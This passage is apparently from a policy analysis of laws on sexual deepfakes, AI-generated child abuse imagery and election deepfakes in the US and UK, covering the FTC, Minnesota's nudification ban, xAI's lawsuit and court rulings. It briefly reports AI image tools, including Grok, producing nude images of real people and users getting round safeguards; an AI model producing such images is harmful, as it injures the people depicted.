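The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of the removal duty the week before it took effect. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites, which it did not name publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026).

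Those letters show how little the Act can require of a toolmaker. In the published template, the FTC (2026) alleges that the site failed to give people a way to request the removal of images, and tells it to contact the agency within 48 hours with a plan to comply. A site could add a form, answer requests on time and go on undressing photographs. If it returned each picture only to the customer who asked for it, a victim might have nothing to find and report. But the FTC also mentions its wider powers in the template. In 2018, seven years before Congress passed a specific law, it alleged that a company had broken the general ban on unfair practices by disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without their consent.

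The FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms in late September 2026 (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It appears not to have sued or fined anyone under the removal duty by then. Four months is a short time for an agency to build a case, particularly when many of the sites probably operate from abroad.

Victims cannot sue under the Act. The 2022 federal law lets them sue over intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would settle this by letting people sue over sexual forgeries of themselves, with set damages of $150,000 or more. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, during the Grok incident, and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill would give victims more reason to sue, but would not make it easier to find the person responsible.

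### Minnesota and California turn to the tools

Minnesota regulates the tools used to make intimate deepfakes, which Congress left out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72, H.F. No. 1606*, in force since 1 August 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such a service. A service is exempt if nudifying an image with it takes technical skill, which protects conventional editing software. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, and the state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

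This law covers every part of the Atelier case. The company is liable when the user gets the picture, even though the man shared nothing. The lingerie picture may also count. To nudify means to realistically show an "intimate part" that the original photograph did not show, and Minnesota's criminal code includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast among intimate parts. Under that wording, even an ordinary bikini image could be unlawful if the woman was fully dressed in the original.

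The same breadth made the law vulnerable to legal challenge. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* reports that the company objected to the definition of an intimate part because it includes areas that people routinely display in public. xAI's other main objection is to strict liability, under which a company can owe penalties even if it did not know of the image and had good filters that a user got round.

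xAI also had support from people with no sympathy for it. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, condemned Grok's images but called the ban badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad". The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. It took no side on whether the court should suspend the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, but argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department that prosecutes users under the TAKE IT DOWN Act thus objected to a state law aimed at the companies whose tools they use.

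Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's law on 4 September. He reasoned that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state (AI Challenge Watch case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). He did not address whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for two months, the regional federal appeals court put it on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

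The appeal was still under way on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that it may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company becomes liable. If the courts require knowledge or recklessness, Minnesota could amend the law to cover companies that ignore warnings or omit basic safeguards. That amendment would bring the law closer to a duty of care and raise the same dispute over which safeguards are reasonable.

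xAI meanwhile told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections", and has begun to sue users who it alleges evaded them. That is a private version of the user liability that Ball favours, and it works only where xAI can identify the user.

California had earlier amended its 2019 civil law, which let victims sue those who made or shared sexual deepfakes. The amendment, AB 621, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Grok images were spreading. It extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the conduct, and lets public prosecutors bring cases. It also covers firms that keep providing services such as payment or hosting to deepfake pornography sites after receiving evidence and a period of notice. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness makes California's law easier to defend than Minnesota's but harder to enforce, because the state must show what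 the company knew.

### General law used against nudification sites and xAI

San Francisco acted against nudification tools without a law written for them. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He used California's unfair competition law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets the city seek an injunction and penalties under that law when a business breaches another statute. The suit relied on bans on deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent and child abuse imagery. In June 2025 one operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business, and by then ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians.

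The city filed its suit 21 months before the FTC could enforce the removal duty against such sites, and it could seek to close the service rather than only require a removal form. Yet the general law depended partly on the narrow ones, because much of the illegality came from the statutes on deepfakes and child abuse imagery. The sum is also small for a business with that much traffic, and anonymous foreign operators may ignore a California court.

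The same law applied to xAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into Grok on 14 January 2026, the day X announced its restrictions, and sent a letter two days later demanding that the company stop creating and distributing the images. He cited the newly amended deepfake law, criminal statutes and the unfair competition law. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI to demand stronger protections. They could act within weeks because they relied on laws already in force, whereas the federal removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Neither letter established that xAI was liable, and X had already begun to change Grok before Bonta sent his.

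### Removal before the Act, and the wrongful-takedown objection

The best evidence on how X treated reports before the removal duty is *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), an experiment in which Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X from accounts they controlled. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks.

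The content was similar, so the difference most likely came from the law behind each report. Under US copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from damages, whereas in 2024 it risked little by ignoring a report of a fake nude. Copyright was of little help to deepfake victims, because the woman in a fake usually does not own the rights to it, and often does not own the rights to the original photograph either.

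The experiment covered only 50 pictures on one platform, X. The people in the pictures did not exist, so X's moderators may have had little reason to believe that anyone had been harmed. Repeating the experiment after 19 May 2026 would test the Act directly, but researchers would need consenting real people, because a valid notice now requires the signature of the person shown or a representative.

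Critics of the removal duty worry that platforms will remove too much. A platform that leaves an image up risks a penalty of $53,088, while the Act protects it from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. With 48 hours to decide, the platform's safest response is to remove whatever someone reports. People could exploit this to take down lawful adult material, news photographs or satire, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the decision. Civil liberties groups raised these concerns before the Act passed.

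Supporters can reply that a notice must contain a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement, which should discourage casual abuse. Mistaken removals are also easier to reverse, since a platform can restore a lawful picture but a victim cannot recall an intimate one after thousands of people have copied it. The 2024 experiment supports them too, since it found that a platform without a legal duty removed nothing.

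The courts have not settled whether the Act is constitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images, and the federal offence has many of the same safeguards, such as a requirement of knowledge and an exception for matters of public concern. Those state laws had no comparable removal duty, so the rulings give less support to the Act's removal duty. The Act's notice provisions also lack the exception for public concern, so someone could submit a valid-looking request to remove a newspaper's photograph even if the exception would prevent prosecution for publishing it.

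Copyright law partly protects against wrongful removals. A person whose post is taken down can send a counter-notice, after which the platform must normally restore the material unless the claimant goes to court, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. Congress left both features out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It could add a penalty for knowingly false notices without delaying any removal. A counter-notice is harder to copy, because automatic restoration would force victims to sue to keep intimate images offline. A quick review by someone outside the platform would suit these cases better.

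## Synthetic child abuse imagery: old bans applied to AI

Victims of sexual deepfakes in South Korea and the United States had to wait for new laws to cover what had happened to them. In the United Kingdom, AI-made sexual images of children were already illegal when image generators became widely available in 2022. Parliament had adopted the key definition in 1994 and did not need to change it. The US Congress passed a ban with a similar test in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down.

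### A definition based on appearance

The Protection of Children Act 1978 banned indecent photographs of children in Britain. In 1994 Parliament extended the ban to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". The definition does not depend on the tool, so it covers AI-generated images as well as pictures pasted together in early editing software. The ban covers making and possessing an image as well as sharing it, so someone who generates one at home and shows nobody commits an offence. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, does not ban making adult deepfakes privately.

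Cartoons and other pictures that don't look like photographs fall under a separate offence of possessing "prohibited images" of children, which Parliament created in 2009. Either way, AI-made material is illegal in the UK, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a page of data and policy notes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The IWF, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, adds that some EU member states still do not ban AI-made material.

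This narrow law lasted because it specifies the result but not the method, whereas Texas's deepfake offence, which covered only video, needed widening after two years. In Fon and Parisi's terms, the British definition went out of date slowly even though the technology changed fast.

Child abuse imagery is also unusually easy to define by appearance, because prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent and there is almost no lawful version for drafters to protect. A sexual image of an adult may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the person shown agreed to it, which nobody can determine from the image alone. The 1994 definition is therefore good evidence that a narrow law can last, but weaker evidence that legislators could have written an equally durable one for adult deepfakes.

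### How much AI-made material the IWF finds

IWF analysts classify material under UK law, whether people report it to them or they find it themselves. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the charity as one of only a few in the world licensed to search actively for such content. The IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

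| Realistic AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | roughly 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Total | roughly 7,000 | 8,029 |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise, and the figure of 13 videos comes from IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026). That January release gave 3,440 videos for 2025, three fewer than the later figure. The charity's headline was a rise of more than 26,000% in videos, which is so large mainly because the starting number was 13. The number of still images fell by about a third over the same period, so the 14% overall rise came entirely from video.

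The fall in images may mean that offenders moved to video as the tools improved, or that analysts missed more of the AI images they saw. IWF analysts used to recognise AI images partly by an overly polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked, because many AI images were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. Some were probably counted as real photographs. AI made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded that year and about 5% of the 63,682 videos reported in its annual summary, but both shares may be too low.

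The counts cover only what analysts found, so they leave out anything people generated on their own computers and never shared. They also do not show how many children are depicted, since one creator may produce a large set of images of the same child. The number of reports is a separate measure. According to IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, the charity assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 of them, but one report may contain many images or only a link.

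### Why similar wording failed in the United States

The difficulty of telling a generated image from a photograph matters more in the United States, because the law there treats an image differently if no real child appears in it. The federal appeals judge Lee (2026) explained how this distinction arose in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the main court decision so far on AI-made imagery.

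In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of children. Its main reasons were that making such an image involves abusing a child, circulating it prolongs the harm, and selling it funds more abuse. In 1996 Congress extended its ban to any computer-generated image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Court struck down that extension in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). It reasoned that an image made without a child does not record a crime, and that the ban went beyond obscenity, which legislatures may prohibit.

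The government had offered four further reasons, and the Court rejected each one:

- Abusers might use the images to groom children. The Court answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because it may reach children.
- The images might encourage abuse. The Court found only a remote connection.
- A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Court thought this implausible, because producers who could sell computer images instead would have little reason to risk prosecution by abusing children.
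- Prosecutors might be unable to tell real images from virtual ones. The Court held that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a way of reaching unlawful speech.

The decision left in place a ban on "morphing", or altering an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual. Nobody had challenged that ban, and the Court observed that such images affect the interests of real children. A nudified photograph of a real child therefore has much weaker constitutional protection than an image of a child who does not exist.

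The American ban was struck down because it was broader than the Constitution allowed, while British courts had no comparable power to strike down a ban for its breadth. Drafting does not explain the different results, because both countries' tests depended on what an image appears to be.

### Obscenity law and the Anderegg decision

Congress responded in 2003 with an offence based on obscenity. It covers an obscene visual depiction "of any kind" that shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. To convict, a jury must find that the average person, applying community standards, would think the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It must also find that the work is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value.

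This offence is broader than the British one for pseudo-photographs because the picture does not have to look real. In March 2026, lawyers for one defendant asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction under it for a hand-drawn cartoon (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). But the offence is narrower than the British one in another respect, because prosecutors must prove obscenity and cannot rely on appearance alone.

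Its weak point turned out to be possession at home. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), it allowed states to punish home possession of images of real children, because the aim was to protect the victims, not to control what the viewer thinks. Neither case dealt with obscene images of children who do not exist.

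In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge over images the defendant had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal.

In the full opinion, Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court rejected the government's attempts to distinguish the earlier cases. The government first argued that the defendant's computer and software had crossed state lines, and the court replied that the films in Stanley almost certainly had too. The government then argued that Stanley protects only obscene material about adults, but the court held that the ruling depended on the material being in the home. The Supreme Court had already rejected the remaining arguments, about grooming, normalising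 abuse, the market for real images and the difficulty of proof, in 2002. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying that decision to modern AI but considered themselves bound by it.

The ruling covers only possession in the home of images that depict no real child, and the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. The government could still win a later case, because the 2002 decision allowed that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse might justify a ban. The Seventh Circuit observed that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

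The effect on cases about real children may be larger. Someone caught with photographs of actual abuse could claim that a computer generated them, and the prosecution would have to prove that a real child was involved or lose the possession charge. British prosecutors don't have this problem because an image that looks like a photograph is enough. In 2002, Supreme Court Justice O'Connor warned that improving technology would make bans on real imagery almost impossible to enforce, and Justice Thomas wrote that the government might then have a compelling reason to regulate some lawful images. Congress could not have closed this American gap by drafting alone.

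In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Calvert (2026) likewise argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, that the decision shows the Court needs to clarify the law.

### Models and manuals

Even the British ban on images did not cover the AI models that produced them. Offenders were training ordinary image models further on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, and some sold the resulting models. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) reports that the IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

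The law had a similar gap for written instructions. A 2015 law made it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. It defined abuse partly by reference to the 1978 Act but left out pseudo-photographs. Possessing a guide to making AI abuse images was therefore generally not a crime, even though possessing the images was. The IWF found such a guide in March 2023 and another in May, which explained how to build a model from existing abuse images. The gap was predictable from the text of the 2015 law, but it had little practical importance before image generators existed.

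The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills both gaps. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs, electronic files and online services made or adapted to create such images. People have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the item was, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for long. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. The Act protects internet providers that merely carry or host a file, but a host must remove the file promptly once it knows what the file is. The Act also extends the manuals offence to guides on making AI abuse images, and creates a matching offence for Scotland.

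The Scottish offence on image-generators is slightly narrower than the one in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs, while the other also covers tools for making non-photographic images. On that wording, a model adapted to make only cartoon images of child abuse would be illegal in London but legal in Edinburgh.

The phrase "made or adapted" excludes a general-purpose model that can produce abuse images only because its developer was careless. Before ministers introduced the bill, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that they were considering an offence that could be used to prosecute technology firms, to close what it called a loophole. But the government's factsheet on the Act says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

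Four members of the House of Lords proposed a duty that would have covered careless developers. Their amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required any provider of an online service, including a large language model, to assess the risk that people would use it to create these images. A provider that found a risk and was already subject to the Online Safety Act would have had to report it to Ofcom within two working days and then agree on steps to reduce it. The Crime and Policing Act's new sections on image-generators contain no such duty, although ministers gained a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, as *Crime and Policing Act 2026: overarching factsheet* (2026) explains.

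The tool offence took much longer than the image ban, which needed no new law. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, just over three years after the IWF found the first guide. Only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official online text marks the offences on image-generators and manuals as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

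### Testing a model without committing the offence

The strictness that made the image ban last also made AI models harder to check. The direct way to learn whether a model will produce abuse imagery is to ask for it, but if the model complies, the tester has made an illegal image. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that most companies had to use indirect and imperfect methods. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", and so could not find out when their safeguards failed.

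A general duty does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a regulator that asks a company to prove its image tool is safe would require evidence the company cannot lawfully collect. The 2026 Act addresses this with a "technology testing defence". Ministers may make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution when they check whether a model can create prohibited material, or whether someone has adapted it to do so. Authorisations can carry conditions and fees, and ministers can withdraw them. The government first planned the scheme only for child abuse material, but in November 2025 it added extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults, so an authorised company could also test whether its model would turn a photograph of an adult into a nude image.

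The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it does not protect anyone until ministers make the regulations and then authorise each tester. AISI expects them to authorise only a small number of organisations, under strict conditions that it is helping the Home Office to design. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government's announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

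The defence allows testing but does not require it, so a company that prefers not to know what its model can do may leave it untested. The IWF points out that no law requires companies to test before release or to share the results. The IWF has an interest, since it may become a tester itself, but the text clearly contains no such duty. The Lords' amendment would have created one, and the testing defence would have made it practicable to comply.

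The United States does not appear to have a comparable scheme. The 2003 obscenity law gives people charged with possession a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. That suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but a serious test may involve thousands of prompts. The Anderegg decision does not help companies either, because it protects possession in a private home and leaves the production charge standing. British authorisation would protect a tester only from British offences, so a Californian developer authorised to run a test in London might commit a federal crime by running the same test at its headquarters.

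## United States: deepfakes in elections

The First Amendment led courts to strike down the American ban on realistic abuse images that show no real child. It is a bigger obstacle for laws on election deepfakes, because courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. States have still passed such laws, starting with Texas and California in 2019. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counts 20 states with these laws by the end of 2024, 16 of which acted that year.

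By June 2026, 31 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, so Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counts 29 in effect. Congress has set no rule on political deepfakes, and some large states have none either. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that House bills in Massachusetts were still stuck in the state Senate in August 2026.

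### Labels, bans and windows

Of the 31 states, 28 require a label, so a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe can often stay on the air if it is labelled. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain fakes even with a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon as a fourth state with a ban, but the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024) describes Oregon's law as a labelling rule.

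Most laws with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election, while Maryland's ban applies all year. Most laws also exclude obvious satire, either explicitly or by covering only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. In most states the candidate shown can sue whoever paid for the ad, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

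The table compares three of the stricter statutes. The Texas column comes from the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* and the Minnesota column from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*. A federal court struck down California's AB 2839 in August 2025, and the window listed for that law comes from Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

| | Texas (2019) | Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | California AB 2839 (2024) |
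|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 30 days | 90 days before a party's nominating convention; otherwise from the start of absentee voting | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after |
| Media | Video only | Video, sound and images | Video, sound and images |
| Subject | Any real person | Any individual | Candidates, officials, ballots and voting equipment |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge or recklessness that it is a deepfake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge or recklessness that it is false |
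| Label | No defence | No defence | Required for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves |
| Who can act | Prosecutors | Prosecutors, the person shown, an injured candidate | The state and anyone who received the material |

A conviction in Texas can bring up to a year in jail. The maximum in Minnesota is usually 90 days, or five years for a repeat offender. A candidate for state or local office who breaks the Minnesota law also forfeits the nomination or the office. Neither statute mentions satire. An obvious joke falls outside both, but a convincing one could be a crime in Minnesota, where the test is whether a reasonable person would believe it. The same joke could be lawful in Texas, where the crime requires intent to deceive.

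### Gaps in the wording

Texas's election deepfake offence does not cover a video published 31 days before a vote, even if people are still sharing it on polling day. Those who share it are probably not liable either, because the offence applies to someone who both creates the video and causes its publication. It does not cover fake photographs or audio recordings.

Texas legislators knew about most of this. In 2023, Johnson's *S.B. No. 1044* proposed a 90-day window and an offence for altered images. Two bills for the 2025 session, González's *H.B. No. 401* and Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795*, would have deleted the statute's window. Talarico's bill would also have added altered images, while exempting cartoons and allowing a label as a defence. Another bill would have extended the offence to images, audio and text made with generative AI. None of these changes had been enacted by August 2026,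 and the statute still had its 2019 wording.

The 2023 version of Minnesota's law covered the 90 days before an election, as the Minnesota Secretary of State's *MINNESOTA LAW REGULATING ELECTION-RELATED DEEP FAKES 2024* (2024) explained to voters. A 2024 amendment added party conventions but tied the rest of the window to absentee voting, which starts 46 days before an election. On the natural reading, the window for the general election of 3 November 2026 opened on 18 September, rather than in early August as it would have under the original text. South Korea's 90-day rule also doesn't cover earlier deepfakes, but a labelling duty applies there before the window opens.

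Fakes that show no real person are harder to cover. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that somebody used AI during California's June 2026 primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, say that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of this kind than about fake candidate ads. The Texas and Minnesota definitions might cover a fake clip of a real poll worker stuffing ballots, since neither requires a candidate. They would not cover an invented worker, a doctored voting machine screen or a synthetic newsreader who gives the wrong polling date. AB 2839 expressly covered ballots and voting machines and would probably have applied to the Los Angeles footage, but the court had struck it down nine months earlier.

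These three laws cover more deceptive editing without AI than one might expect. Texas and Minnesota do not mention AI in their definitions, so a fake made by hand in ordinary editing software can count. Minnesota does exclude human impersonators, however convincing. All three laws leave out real footage with a false caption, because the events in it did occur. States that define the offence by the use of AI leave much more deceptive editing uncovered. Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that any definition based on AI will fail, because people can avoid a narrow one by switching tools, and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing and perhaps autocomplete.

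Small private channels are mainly an enforcement problem. Sending a fake to a neighbourhood group chat is "dissemination" in the ordinary sense, although the Minnesota leaflet describes the offence as covering anyone who "widely" shares one. But Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* notes that a fake can move through messaging platforms before officials know it exists. Some labelling laws would not apply to the sender anyway. Utah's covers campaign committees, parties and others who spend campaign contributions, so it does not cover a private citizen with a free app.

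### Counts from 2024 and 2026

The best-known study of deepfakes in the 2024 elections is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published that December by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined 78 cases from around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED, and assessed whether each was meant to deceive and what it would have cost to make without AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, some of which were plainly useful, such as the AI newsreaders that Venezuelan journalists used to avoid reprisals. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator for a few hundred dollars. The paper also cites a News Literacy Project count in which crude edits and miscaptioned footage appeared seven times as often as AI fakes.

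This supports the worry that laws that depend on AI miss most deception and burden some honest uses. It is weaker evidence that election deepfakes do not matter, because WIRED's list contained only cases that somebody noticed, and the study did not measure whether any of them changed a vote. The study also describes the tools and habits of 2024. As late as April 2025, Kuckuk (2025), testifying in Vermont for the National Conference of State Legislatures, said that campaigns were not using deepfakes much "yet".

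The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms up to 11 October, with total spending of $137 million, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). That is about $620,000 an ad, so these were mostly professional productions by sponsors whom regulators could find. Labelling laws are better suited to such ads than to anonymous fakes. However, Kuckuk summarised the research as showing that labels have small effects, that their wording matters and that they may hurt the campaigns that use them.

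Wesleyan's count is not a count of deepfakes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads with defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game containing a "Death to America" card, and some of those props need no false image of a candidate. *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (Washington Examiner, 2026) covers both videos in which Spencer Pratt saves Los Angeles as Batman and fakes that show the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic colleagues. Pratt made the videos of himself, and nobody could take them for news. The Massie fakes used his likeness against him, but a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable viewer would believe them. Wesleyan also counted only paid advertising, so its figure leaves out material like the Pratt videos, for which no comparable count seems to exist.

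Prosecutions are even rarer. No case under the Texas or Minnesota offence appears to have reached a verdict by the midterms, and in most of the litigation speakers and platforms have sued the states. The fines and jail terms in these statutes may deter professional campaigns, which have lawyers, but there is little sign yet that they deter anyone else.

### California's two laws in court

A ruling that a statute is invalid removes all of its restrictions, while a gap in coverage leaves only some conduct lawful. Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 17 September 2024 were ruled invalid. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates near an election when users reported them.

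In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which Kamala Harris, in a cloned voice, called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Newsom condemned the video and said it should be illegal. According to Kohls's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024), he sued within minutes of the signing. X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges. On 2 October Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839, which had been in force for fifteen days.

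In the first of his final rulings, the judge struck down California's AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He based the decision on Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws. This seriously limits what any state can do, because a platform is often the only party that can act on an anonymous fake before polling day. Congress could write an exception to Section 230 for an election rule, though the First Amendment would still apply.

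AB 2839 fell on 29 August under the First Amendment. In United States District Court, E.D. California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez reasoned in steps:

- The law treated speech differently according to its subject, its viewpoint and its speaker. A fake that harmed a candidate was unlawful, for example, while one that flattered a candidate was not. California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means of achieving it.
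- The law did not fit the existing exceptions for defamation and fraud, because it required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and let any recipient sue.
- The aim was compelling. Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and can keep voters at home.
- The means were too broad. The state already had defamation and privacy law, and had not shown that fact-checking and counter-speech would fail.

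California answered that satire was exempt if it carried a disclaimer. Mendez replied that the required label would fill the whole screen in many videos and would "kill the joke". He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

Later evidence has weakened part of his reasoning about counter-speech. He relied on expert evidence that X's Community Notes and Grok were already working as fact-checkers at scale. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. Voters who ask a chatbot whether a clip is real may well get a wrong answer.

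Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, and another would let only candidates who had actually suffered harm sue. Most existing statutes leave out lies about how to vote, which states have the strongest case for restricting, and concentrate on speech about candidates, which the Constitution protects most. Powers Gardner and Cleland likewise want legislators to punish narrow forms of deception, whatever tool is used.

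California appealed on 19 September 2025. In their March 2026 reply, the challengers defend the Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 and add First Amendment arguments. The appeals court appears not to have ruled as of August 2026. A third California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to label AI-made ads and was not part of these cases, so the count of 29 understates what California law covers.

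Both states that lost in court have since adopted broader rules. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect on 3 August 2026, requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general. In July Hawaii banned deepfakes in advertisements without the consent of the person shown. Because neither rule singles out elections, they should be harder to challenge as restrictions on political speech, but they are not designed for a deepfake of a ballot-counting room.

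### Minnesota's law survives for now

Kohls also sued Minnesota, with a state legislator, Mary Franson. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law. She held that Kohls's labelled parodies were not realistic enough to be deepfakes under Minnesota's definition, so the law did not put him at risk, and that Franson had waited too long. Mendez thought that ordinary viewers might take the same kind of video as authentic, partly because California's own lawyers had told him so.

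X challenged Minnesota's deepfake law in a separate case. In July 2025 the court put X's constitutional claims on hold while the Kohls case was on appeal, but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, 2025, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*). Judge Provinzino rejected that claim in December because X had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). The law punishes people who knowingly or recklessly spread a deepfake in order to affect an election, which seldom describes a company hosting millions of posts. This limit protected the law from Section 230, but it also means the law does little to make platforms act.

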